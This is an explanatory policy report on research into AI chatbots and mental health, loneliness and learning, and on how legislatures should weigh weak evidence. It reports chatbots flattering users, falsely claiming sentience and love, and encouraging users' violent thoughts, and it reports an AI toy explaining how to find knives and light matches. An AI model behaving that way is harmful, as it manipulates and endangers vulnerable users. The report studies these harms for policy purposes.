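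*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a longer trial that found no such benefit. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the chatbot made no overall difference to their loneliness, social health or relationships. This is weak evidence that there is no effect, because a simple comparison of two groups that small reliably detects only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically lie from the average.) Most effects in this field, if they exist, are much smaller.

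Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults, enough to look for small effects, talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model by directly adjusting its internal calculations, ranging from a cold, formal version to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Participants' sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment, was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions.

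The warmer versions had no measurable effect on mental health. The difference in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This narrow interval makes an average effect of any practical size unlikely, at least over a month of short conversations. However, people assigned to emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

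Averages could still hide dependence in a minority of users. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed this pattern. The pattern is based on participants' ratings and is not a clinical diagnosis. A policymaker drafting limits on human-like design could therefore cite this trial as evidence about attachment, but not as evidence that such design damages mental health. The researchers also did not randomly assign anyone to go without a chatbot. They compared their participants with people who had a single conversation, but those people belonged to a separate trial.

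### Taking the chatbot away

*Optimising for Flourishing* (August 2026) said that there was still relatively little research on the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health, and that the OpenAI and MIT trial had no group that abstained. Three months later, Zhao and colleagues published a trial of abstention. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to stop using AI assistants, half for 14 days and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people were sending messages to ChatGPT from other devices.

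Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations. 84.4% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so companionship was not the main use for most of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Some participants described turning to people for such things, but only in 7.7% of the written answers.

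This result is not yet a sound basis for a law. The effect is small, and its p-value of 0.028 is not far below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Zhao and colleagues had designed the trial to detect an effect three times as large. They found no change in mood or broader well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have felt that two weeks without AI should have done them good. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the estimates stayed similar when the researchers corrected for this. Everyone in the trial was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably excluded the people most attached to AI.

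The trial also provides little evidence that more daily use means more harm. Abstaining helped people who had had their accounts for longer, but how long they used AI each day made no difference. If that holds up, it weakens the case for break prompts and daily limits, which are based on the idea that the amount of use matters.

De Freitas and Zhao could both be right about loneliness. People may well feel less lonely after an evening with a chatbot than after an evening alone, and two weeks without one may also push them to call a friend when they otherwise would not have. A legislator who wants to know whether chatbots make people lonely first has to decide what those people would be doing instead, which surely differs between a busy office worker and a housebound widower.

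### Flattery, judgement and learning

The evidence on sycophancy has become stronger. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 participants in total, though JCOTS describes a single experiment with a representative sample of 3,000. The finding about people's social lives comes from only one of the five studies, which had 1,364 participants. In that study, Americans discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, or had no chatbot. Those who got the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who got the neutral one.

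This is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so researchers should repeat the study before legislators rely on it. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Flattery is most likely to do harm in those conversations, and its effect on a typical week of chatbot use may be smaller. The comparison with a neutral chatbot can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

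In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering version, mainly because they felt it understood them. This is a problem for any law that would let users set the level of flattery.

Flattery may also affect judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which people became less willing to consider their own role in a conflict after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which such conversations made people's political views more extreme. Their own three-week study found no comparable change. People who had used the flattering chatbot were no less humble about their opinions than those who had used the neutral one, and they didn't rate themselves more highly against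 the average person. The effect of one conversation may wear off, or it may be limited to the dispute just discussed. Nobody has yet shown that flattery makes people's judgement worse in general.

For learning, the clearest evidence comes from a high school in Turkey. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly 1,000 students maths practice with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that offered hints written with teachers' help, or with no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better during practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam they took on their own. Students with the hints scored 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The trial covered one subject in one school, with a model from 2023, so the size of the effects may be different today. It still suggests that the quality of homework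 can be a misleading measure of learning.

### Following the same people for a year

Trials of a few weeks can't detect effects that build up slowly. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They surveyed the participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, in answer to a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

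The study gives good evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, but mixed evidence that chatbot use then makes them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Outside events could also explain the result. For example, someone who loses a job may turn to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by June because of the job loss.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion product, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used chatbots intensively at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. How intensively people used them at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. Among the 331 who answered the second survey and still used chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose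 from 173 to 217.

Zhang and colleagues can't show that companionship predicts lower well-being "through" lower human interaction, as the study's title claims. They measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so they can't tell which changed first. Only 439 people, or 37%, returned for that survey. Most of the loss had an innocuous reason, since about 60% of the original participants had left the website where they were recruited. But those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than was typical. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction works only to the extent that they measured the relevant differences.

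The table compares the main studies that lasted two weeks or longer.

| Study | People and length | Comparison | Main result | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 for four weeks | Text and voice; personal and other topics | Slightly less lonely on average; heavier users lonelier | Nobody went without a chatbot, and people chose their own hours |
| Word-game trial | 183 for three weeks | AI companion or word games | No overall effect | Too small to detect modest effects |
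| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks | Warmer or colder chatbot | More attachment, no gain in mental health | No randomised group without a chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 for three weeks | Flattering or neutral chatbot | Slightly less satisfied with social contact | Exploratory measure; topics where flattery is riskiest |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 for two weeks, with a later follow-up | 14 days or one day without AI | Slightly less lonely without AI | People knew their group; uneven dropout |
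| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 for 12 months | The same people over time | More use predicted loneliness on one measure of two | Not randomised; exploratory |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182, then 439 after about 12 months | Heavier and lighter users | Sustained use went with lower well-being | 63% did not return; order of events unclear |

These studies provide little evidence about children, because Zhang's participants were all 18 or older and the trials recruited adults. Yet many of the laws in force or on their way concern minors, and the evidence lawmakers have about minors comes from surveys of use, simulated conversations and individual cases. JCOTS also calls the scientific evidence on minors limited.

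### The records of 19 people who came to harm

In the more than 390,000 messages that Moore and colleagues analysed, chatbots claimed to be sentient, returned declarations of love and routinely flattered users. When a user voiced thoughts of violence towards other people, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. According to the Stanford brief, most of the people who developed delusions believed that their chatbot was sentient and had formed a strong bond with it. This is the best available evidence on how these delusions develop, and it suggests questions to test, such as whether a chatbot that refuses to claim feelings produces fewer delusions.

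For most purposes the study's sample size is 19 people, although the number of messages makes it look larger. There are about 20,000 messages per person, and one person who mentioned suicide hundreds of times could dominate the percentages.

All 19 users had also come to harm. If chatbots flatter nearly everybody, then finding flattery in these records doesn't show that it caused the delusions, just as finding that 19 lung cancer patients all drank coffee wouldn't show that coffee caused their cancer. Researchers would need a comparison group of people who used the same chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. If the chatbots had claimed sentience to the harmed users much more often than to the others, the evidence that such claims contribute to harm would be far stronger. It is unclear whether researchers can get the records for this comparison.

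### Why a trial can hardly settle rare, severe harms

The trials so far measured common things, such as loneliness and satisfaction. Legislators are often more worried about psychosis and suicide. Suppose that a severe harm strikes one person in 10,000 each year without chatbots and two in 10,000 with them. Researchers who want to detect this doubling have to decide how sure they want to be. By convention they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is called 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

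$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the yearly risks in the two groups, 0.0001 and 0.0002. The values of $z$ come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power, so the squared sum is about 7.85. The term in square brackets is about 0.0003, and the denominator is 0.0001 squared, or 0.00000001. This gives

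$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0003}{0.00000001} \approx 235{,}000$$

The trial would need about 470,000 people altogether for a year. The result would depend on roughly 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. If a fifth of the participants dropped out, as in Zhao's trial, the researchers would need to start with nearly 590,000. Paying one group $40 a week to stay off AI, as Zhao and colleagues did, would cost about $490 million.

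Smaller effects require much larger trials, because halving the difference between the two risks roughly quadruples the number of people needed. If chatbots raised the risk by 10%, from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, the trial would need more than 16 million people per group. That increase would still matter, because among 900 million users it would mean 9,000 more people harmed every year.

The existing trials are therefore too small to show that severe harm is rare. Even if none of Fang's 981 participants had suffered a psychotic episode, the true rate could have been as high as about 3 in 1,000 over the month, which is dozens of times the yearly rate in the example. (When researchers observe no cases among $n$ people, the upper end of the 95% range is roughly $3/n$.) A company that says no trial has linked its product to suicide may be telling the truth, but no trial so far has been nearly large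 enough to find such a link.

It would be more practical for researchers to run trials on a more common warning sign, such as serious suicidal thoughts. If 2% of one group had them and 4% of the other, about 1,140 people per group would be enough to detect the difference, which is within reach of the teams that ran the trials above. But a safeguard might reduce the warning sign without preventing deaths, so researchers would also have to show that deaths fall when the warning sign does.

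Researchers can instead start with people who have already come to harm, as epidemiologists did with smoking and lung cancer. In a case-control study, they compare what patients and similar healthy people did beforehand. Suppose that 30% of the healthy group used chatbots heavily, and that heavy use doubles the odds of a psychotic episode. By the same formula, about 140 patients and 140 healthy people would be enough. This design costs less because researchers don't have to wait for rare events, but it is also easier to get wrong. A person in the early stages of psychosis may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and heavy use would then look like a cause when it was a symptom. Patients may also misremember how much they used the chatbot or when they started. Dated chat records would help with both problems, since they show how much someone used the chatbot before the first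 signs of illness.

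## The case for limiting rules to what sound evidence supports

Researchers have tested few of the safeguards in chatbot laws, and no trial has been large enough to detect rare, severe harm. Some researchers and policy analysts conclude that legislators should restrict chatbots only where sound evidence supports the restriction. They argue that rules based on weak findings may fail or cut people off from help, and that scientists who oversell such findings will lose the public's trust. Most who hold this view still want some rules now, and all want more research.

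Supporters of this view have different concerns. Andrew Przybylski and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute are mainly worried about the quality of the science. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, is also worried about privacy, free speech and the benefits that people might lose. Celeste Campos-Castillo studies chatbot users and objects to particular safeguards that she thinks could hurt them. Much of the evidence these supporters use is about social media, which researchers have studied for far longer than chatbots.

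### Three reports with conflicting advice

*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), a chapter of the annual World Happiness Report, compares the advice of three American bodies on social media and teenagers. The US Surgeon General's office called in May 2023 for policies that further limit children's access. The National Academies, which Congress chartered to give scientific advice, cautioned against restrictions on whole populations. The American Psychological Association wrote that social media is not inherently good or bad for young people and recommended changes to particular features.

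The three bodies made 1,063 citations in total, to 617 distinct journal articles and other sources. Of these articles, 355 were mainly about the effects of social media. Only four of the 617 (0.6%) appeared in all three bodies' reports, and another 20 appeared in two. The chapter's figure of less than 1% overlap is therefore correct only for articles that all three cited, since 3.9% were cited by more than one. The Surgeon General's office cited just 64 journal articles, which limited the possible three-way overlap to about 10%, but four out of a possible 64 is still remarkably few.

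To test whether the bodies disagreed because they relied on different kinds of study, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski used an AI system to classify the articles' abstracts. They found no significant differences in method or subject after correcting for the number of comparisons. Only 59 of the 355 articles (16.6%) used methods that could plausibly support a causal claim, and 82% looked at social media or screen time in general without naming a platform. The Surgeon General's office, which wanted the strictest limits, had the highest share of potentially causal studies, at 15 of 49, compared with 44 of 287 for the National Academies.

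The researchers therefore attribute the conflicting advice mostly to how each body interpreted and presented its evidence. Some citations had almost nothing to do with the claims they were meant to support. The APA wrote that infinite scroll is particularly risky for young people because they are less able to stop, and cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. The APA also cited studies of laptops distracting students in class to support a claim about the lack of time limits. The Surgeon General's office cited research to support its claim that graphic content can make self-harm seem normal, but left out the finding from the same research that users often encouraged one another to stop or seek treatment.

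More often, the problem was missing detail. A large British study found that girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15 were especially sensitive to social media. The National Academies reported those ages, but the APA wrote only that risks are likely to be greater in early adolescence. About a fifth of the APA's citations were to work by members of its advisory panel, compared with 3% for the National Academies.

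These examples can't show how common the errors were. One researcher did most of the coding, the pair did not check every citation, and they say strictly inaccurate citations were rare. Their own chapter also has errors. It dates the National Academies' report to December 2024, but *To Minimize Harms and Maximize Benefits of Social Media to Adolescent Health* (Lowry, 2023) announced the report's release on December 13, 2023. The chapter also gives the number of articles shared by exactly two bodies as 20 in one place and 19 in another. Careful people make such mistakes, which is a good reason to have someone else check their work.

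The bodies also disagreed because they had asked different questions. The National Academies looked for proof that social media changes teenagers' health across the population, the Surgeon General's office looked for proof that it is sufficiently safe, and neither found what it was looking for. Both can be right about the same studies, because when evidence is weak, the conclusion depends on which claim has to be proved. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, also start from the question of safety, but they consider the evidence of harm overwhelming. Their chapter appears in the same World Happiness Report as Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski's.

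### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) reviewed research published mostly between January 2018 and May 2023 and concluded that the literature did not show that social media causes changes in adolescents' health at the population level. Most studies had measured people only once, and the associations they found were generally small. Even knowing whether social media use or distress came first may not show whether one caused the other. The report gives the example of a teenager who turns to social media on learning of their parents' divorce and shows distress over the divorce only months later.

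The committee also suspected that average effects are small because good and bad experiences partly cancel out. Teenagers who are gay, transgender, seriously ill or bereaved, for instance, may find support online that they lack at home. The committee accepted that restrictions would be justified to protect the most vulnerable if social media were, overall, somewhere between harmful and neutral. But because some teenagers benefit, it judged broad restrictions on teenagers' access "neither practical nor desirable".

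The committee still recognised that social media harms some adolescents, and it called an analysis of Facebook's gradual spread across college campuses compelling evidence of potential harm. The Columbian reported that some adolescent mental health experts challenged the committee's conclusion. Linda Charmaraman, a researcher at Wellesley who was not involved, agreed with the committee that sweeping limits should wait for more conclusive evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn’t yet support broad restrictions on teens’ access to social media* (2023).

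Legislators can apply the National Academies committee's standard of proof to chatbots, but its conclusion about platforms doesn't automatically carry over. The committee reasoned that platforms do not themselves cause the harassment that people commit on them, though companies should help to stop it. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the message comes from the chatbot itself, not from another user.

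### How a rule can fail or do harm

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* that technology regulations based on insufficient evidence are "potentially harmful". Przybylski, one of the paper's six authors, discloses paid work as an adviser to Sync, a digital wellbeing programme. He and a co-author also disclose contributions to a research collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, which they say did not need Meta's approval.

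Supporters of this view draw their best examples from limits on games and screen time that seem to have failed or lacked good evidence. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., and research suggested the law had no effect. China limits minors to three hours of video games a week, but one study suggested that this did not make heavy play less common. The American Academy of Pediatrics used to recommend no screens before age two and at most two hours a day after that. It rewrote that advice in 2016 after a review found too little evidence for specific limits, yet the World Health Organization adopted a similar rule in 2019.

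An ineffective rule is not necessarily harmful, and gaming curfews are only loosely comparable to limits on chatbots. But Mansfield and colleagues argue that time limits and age cut-offs could make things worse, either by shifting responsibility from companies with harmful content to parents or by leading to mass use of unproven age-estimation technology. They want flexible, targeted regulation instead of blanket laws that specify ages, features or hours.

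Campos-Castillo and her co-author Linnea Laestadius make the most specific argument that a chatbot rule could harm users, although researchers have yet to run the experiments on reminders that would test it. They argue that a reminder could distress isolated users and could also strengthen attachment, because people confide more in a chatbot they believe won't judge them. In the extreme case, Campos-Castillo told UW-Milwaukee, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide. One message can't establish that reminders create such a wish, but it is a reason to include people at high risk, with proper safeguards, in tests of reminders.

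In The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), Campos-Castillo adds that the risks of reminders would fall unevenly, because people who lack social support or medical care are more inclined to turn to chatbots. A reminder could therefore help the average user slightly while hurting the worst off. Oduro, by contrast, recommends replacing one-time notices with regular reminders, and an APA health advisory encourages developers to include them. Legislators who ask about reminders already face the kind of disagreement that Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found about social media.

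A ban can also make research harder. California's SB 867 proposed to keep toys with companion chatbots off the market until 2031. Hinduja (2026) argues in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* that researchers would know about as little at the end of the ban as at the start. He would rather have the toys scrutinized. When the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested a talking teddy bear called Kumma, the toy explained where to find knives and how to light a match. After the group published its findings, the company withdrew the bear and ran a safety audit. This is a good argument for testing toys but a weaker one against a ban, because the dangerous bear was already on sale when the group tested it. Researchers could still study children in other states during a ban, and the National Academies' committee recommended studying the consequences of new restrictions.

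The claim that bans cut people off from help needs evidence too. Trials with adults have had mixed results, and there is hardly any trial evidence on teenagers, whom most proposed bans would exclude. A legislator who demands proof of harm before passing a ban should be equally sceptical about the benefits it would supposedly take away.

### ITIF's proposals

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 2026), by Alex Ambrose, gives the most detailed list of acceptable rules. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and violent attacks show a need for effective regulation. She supports requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, as California's SB 243 does, and to label paid content in their replies. She also argues that chatbots providing professional services such as therapy should meet standards comparable to those for humans.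 Utah, for example, requires licensed therapists to help develop and review mental health chatbots.

Ambrose proposes a "child flag" to protect children without checking everyone's age. Parents would set it once on a child's phone or computer, which would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for flagged users. Parents could also use controls to limit time, rewards or flattering language. Ambrose wants Congress to prioritise funding for research into how AI companions affect different groups, and welcomes a provision in the CHATBOT Act that directs the National Science Foundation to study children's social development.

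Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, time limits, warning labels and bans on sycophancy. Some of her reasons depend on evidence, such as evidence that users tend to ignore labels and children tend to get around bans. Her other reasons would hold no matter how strong the evidence of harm became. For example, age checks can expose adults' identities, and time limits may violate the constitutional right to free speech.

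ITIF does not hold its own proposals to the same standard. Ambrose cites no trial showing that child flags or parental controls reduce harm, and both depend on parents using them. Her argument about sycophancy is also weak. She cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred flattering chatbots even when the advice was bad, as support for pairing affirming language with safe systems. But people can prefer what is bad for them, as Ibrahim's experiments on flattery suggest. Her objection that lawmakers can't easily define sycophancy is stronger, because companies have to know what a law forbids.

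At an ITIF event, Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, compared AI to electricity and asked what would have happened if early users had needed paperwork or an age check before plugging in an appliance. People who call for more research don't necessarily want regulation to wait for it. According to Route Fifty's *‘More research needed’ on regulating human and AI relationships*, Melodi Dinçer of the Tech Justice Law Project also called for much more research, but suggested that regulating the companies might be easier than regulating particular companion chatbots.

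### What a legislature should ask of a report on AI

Any legislature that commissions a report on AI could repeat the problems that Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found. Citing many studies does little to prevent them, since bodies that used similar kinds of evidence reached conflicting conclusions. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski recommend that such bodies disclose their members' conflicts of interest and publish how they searched for and selected studies, ideally registering the plan in advance. Dedicated staff or outside auditors could then check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for.

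For the most important studies, the report should state who took part, what the researchers measured and how large the effect was. Virginia's JCOTS report shows why. It described Ibrahim's five studies of flattery as one large experiment, which made the finding about social lives look better supported than it is.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also want reports to include contrary findings and to use standard terms for confidence, as the UN's climate panel does. They suggest recruiting authors who disagree and having them state what evidence would change their minds. A report on chatbots and loneliness might say that its authors would withdraw their recommendation for daily limits if a year-long trial found no difference in loneliness between users and abstainers. Legislators could then tell when to revisit a law based on that recommendation.

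The legislature should decide whether companies must show that a chatbot is safe or the state must show that it is dangerous. This is largely a political choice, and researchers shouldn't make it implicitly through their wording. The legislature should also ask for separate assessments of the problem and of each proposed remedy. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski point out that identifying a problem does not justify any particular response, and they did not examine whether the three bodies' recommendations would work.

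The right length for a report is hard to judge. The National Academies' report has 287 pages and the APA's first advisory has six. A busy legislator will read the shorter one, so a commission could ask for a short summary that cites a fuller account for every claim. Nobody yet knows whether careful reports influence governments more than short, overconfident ones, and Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski list this as a question for future research.

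### The objection that demands for proof cause delay

Critics answer that researchers may take many years to establish causation while users remain exposed. Welsey‐Smith and Fleming (2025), in *Debate*, argue that difficulty determining causation should not delay action on social media, because even small harms matter when almost every teenager is exposed. They favour age verification and regulation of harmful design features. Companies can also exploit demands for proof by withholding the data needed to provide it, as critics say the tobacco and fossil fuel industries did.

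The National Academies identify another drawback of waiting. They note that if everyone in a population smoked, smoking could explain little about why some people developed lung cancer and others did not, because researchers would have no non-smokers for comparison. As more people use chatbots every day, researchers could likewise run out of non-users to study, which may make evidence harder to collect as the need for it grows.

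Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski reply that policymakers always act on incomplete information. They say the question is "not whether to act under uncertainty" but how to describe the evidence for each option honestly. In a 2025 University of Oxford announcement, Przybylski also called for "active steps now" to make AI safe for children. Several supporters of this view also want to end the companies' control of the evidence. The National Academies doubted that companies would cooperate voluntarily, so they asked Congress to pass a law giving researchers access to social media data. Mansfield and colleagues propose that users donate their own data and that research teams continually update reviews of the evidence.

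This reply answers the charge that they want to do nothing, but it leaves open how strong the evidence must be before a legislature may restrict a product, and what should happen if companies keep their records closed. The gap matters most for rare harms. Trials large enough to detect them are impractical, so a legislature that insisted on trial evidence might never act on suicide or psychosis, even if chatbots were causing both. Orben and Matias try to fill this gap with "minimum viable evidence," a threshold set case by case.

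### Measures this position would accept today

People who hold this view have not agreed on a common programme, and the National Academies' committee was writing about social media. Their recommendations still suggest how a legislator who agrees with them might treat the main proposals for chatbots.

| Measure | Likely verdict | Who supports that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Accept | All of them want more research; ITIF and the National Academies ask for public funding |
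| Researchers' access to company data | Accept | The National Academies want a law for social media; Mansfield and colleagues want access for AI too |
| Referral of suicidal users to crisis services | Accept | ITIF |
| Parental controls, child flags and labels on paid content | Accept | ITIF |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Test first | Campos-Castillo and Laestadius; ITIF considers such labels mostly ineffective |
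| Fixed time limits | Reject | Mansfield and colleagues; ITIF |
| Bans for all minors | Reject | ITIF; the National Academies opposed broad restrictions on social media |

Crisis referral is on the accepted list even though researchers have yet to show that it leads chatbot users to get help, probably because requiring it mistakenly would do little harm. A mistaken ban could take a useful product away from millions of teenagers, so a ban needs much stronger evidence. In practice, even supporters of this position don't demand the same proof for every rule, and they could accept a temporary or easily reversed restriction on weaker evidence than a permanent one.

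## The case for acting on early evidence of serious harm

Supporters of early action think a legislature should protect people from a dangerous product before researchers have measured exactly how dangerous it is. They point out that a few well-documented injuries have been enough to change the rules for other products, and that people can be harmed while governments wait for better evidence. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, a computer scientist at Cornell University, have made this case in the most detail. JCOTS reached a similar conclusion for Virginia. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that spent years working on the psychological and social risks of social media, fears that governments will be as slow to act on AI as they were on social media.

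### From one death to a rule for everyone

Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2017. A London coroner's inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content". Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, call this finding a challenge for science because researchers still disagree about whether and how digital technologies harm people. The psychiatrist who reviewed what the platforms had shown Molly reported losing sleep for weeks. Her father had her phone, but technology companies took years to give the coroner's court data about her last months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*.

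In March 2026, Orben told British MPs that if a toy had killed four children, people would demand its recall without asking how it affected the average child (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Social media age restrictions*, 2026). Her main reservation was that banning social media for children is more like banning all toys. She would therefore weigh the benefits and harms across the whole population, where she considers the evidence mixed. JCOTS makes the same product-safety argument, but this is not independent support, because JCOTS took the argument from written evidence that Orben's research group gave Parliament.

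Orben described the choice as one of "inferential risk", which means weighing the risk of acting on incomplete evidence against the risk of letting harm accumulate. Legislating is slow even when lawmakers don't wait for the science. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, told the same committee that Britain's Online Safety Act took eight years and its codes of practice another two. The Center for Humane Technology points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

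The Center says that strong evidence about social media arrived only after a generation had grown up with it. Orben, however, recalls in Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check* (2025) telling an audience of worried parents that researchers can identify some harms but can't say that social media is the main cause of worsening mental health among children. Faster research would have solved the problem the Center describes, but if Orben is right, the proof still hasn't arrived, and a legislature that insists on it could wait indefinitely.

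The Center mostly proposes better measurement, such as public scores for how well AI products handle mental health crises or support critical thinking. It acknowledges that AI can also reduce symptoms of depression and help people learn. In its essay, the Center therefore argues for urgency but not for any particular restriction.

### Why the proof doesn't arrive

Orben and Matias blame a cycle in which each failure makes the next more likely. The University of Cambridge's summary of their paper and Orben's column describe these steps:

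1. Companies release products to millions of people and look for problems afterwards. They spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to universities and charities.
2. Those outside scientists lack money and data. Orben's team often has to ask people how long they spent online, because companies won't reveal what users saw. Funders tend to help only once public concern is already high.
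3. Causal evidence comes late. Following people takes years, and by then the product has changed. TikTok had 17.7 million monthly users in Britain within two years of its 2018 launch.
4. Governments struggle to regulate, because companies can point to the lack of proof.
5. With little threat of regulation, companies have even less reason to study safety. Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to fund much safety research without causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

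The fourth step fits social media better than it fits chatbots. Congress still has no law specifically about social media, but states have passed at least 18 chatbot laws since 2025 despite weak evidence. The fifth step may still apply to chatbots, because a law that requires a pop-up every three hours gives a company no reason to find out whether the pop-up helps.

### Registers, parallel tests and lower thresholds

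To find harms sooner, Orben and Matias propose public registers where people can report what happened to them, as they already do for polluted waterways and car crashes. Officials could also add information about digital technology to existing records, such as death records and domestic violence databases. Adding to existing records may be more useful to researchers, because death records cover everyone who died, not only those whose families filed a report.

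They also want researchers to test safeguards while they are still studying the harm. Designers and scientists now often have to show that a product causes harm before they may test a remedy. If each stage takes three years, a tested safeguard is ready after six years, or after three if both stages run at the same time. Testing safeguards can also reveal harms. If people sleep better once a chatbot stops sending late-night messages, those messages were probably keeping them awake. Orben is leading a similar trial of social media curfews in Bradford, in northern England.

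"Minimum viable evidence" is a proposed flexible threshold for starting to test safeguards. Policymakers and researchers would need less evidence of harm before testing a safeguard if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. Panels of affected people or members of the public could set the threshold, as could "science courts", groups of experts who would make rapid assessments. The choice of panel could matter a great deal, since bereaved parents and software engineers may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

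Under this rule, hiding data would lead to earlier intervention. But a company whose own research showed severe harm might still prefer secrecy, because disclosure could lead to lawsuits as well as tests. Tech Policy Press' *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science* summarises a related proposal by Matias and the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, who want people to document and act on cases where companies deliberately avoid research that might reveal harm.

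Orben's column gives a slightly broader version of the rule, in which the threshold falls whenever safety information is inadequate and nobody can produce it quickly, whether or not the company is to blame. An honest start-up with a new chatbot and no data would face a lower threshold under this version but perhaps not under the other.

Both versions cover when to begin testing, but not how much evidence a permanent restriction needs. Ravi Iyer of the University of Southern California would go further. According to Computer Weekly, he told a UK inquiry that the quickest way to reduce harm is to presume harmful designs unsafe and make companies prove otherwise.

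### Ranked lists and "Bad if True"

Orben and Matias's last proposal comes from green chemistry, the effort to design less hazardous chemicals. An independent body keeps lists of chemical products ranked by their potential for harm, which encourages manufacturers to develop safer alternatives. A similar list for chatbots might rank designs such as a companion that begs users not to leave.

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, describes a "Bad if True" list, a central register of early evidence from severe incidents. Each entry would warn of a possible harm, not confirm it. Entries would move up, down or off the list as new evidence showed whether the harm was real and how extensive it was. Scientists could use the list to choose what to study and to justify grant applications, while companies and regulators could start work on solutions before the evidence was strong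 enough to justify a rule.

For example, the suspicion that chatbots worsen delusions by claiming to be sentient could enter near the top of the list because of the 19 harmed users whose chat records Moore and colleagues analysed. Comparing those users with equally heavy users who stayed well could then move the suspicion up or down.

Consumer Reports thinks such a list would be especially useful for products that behave differently for each user. Laboratory tests and population surveys can easily miss a harm that affects only a small group.

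### Virginia's lessons from social media

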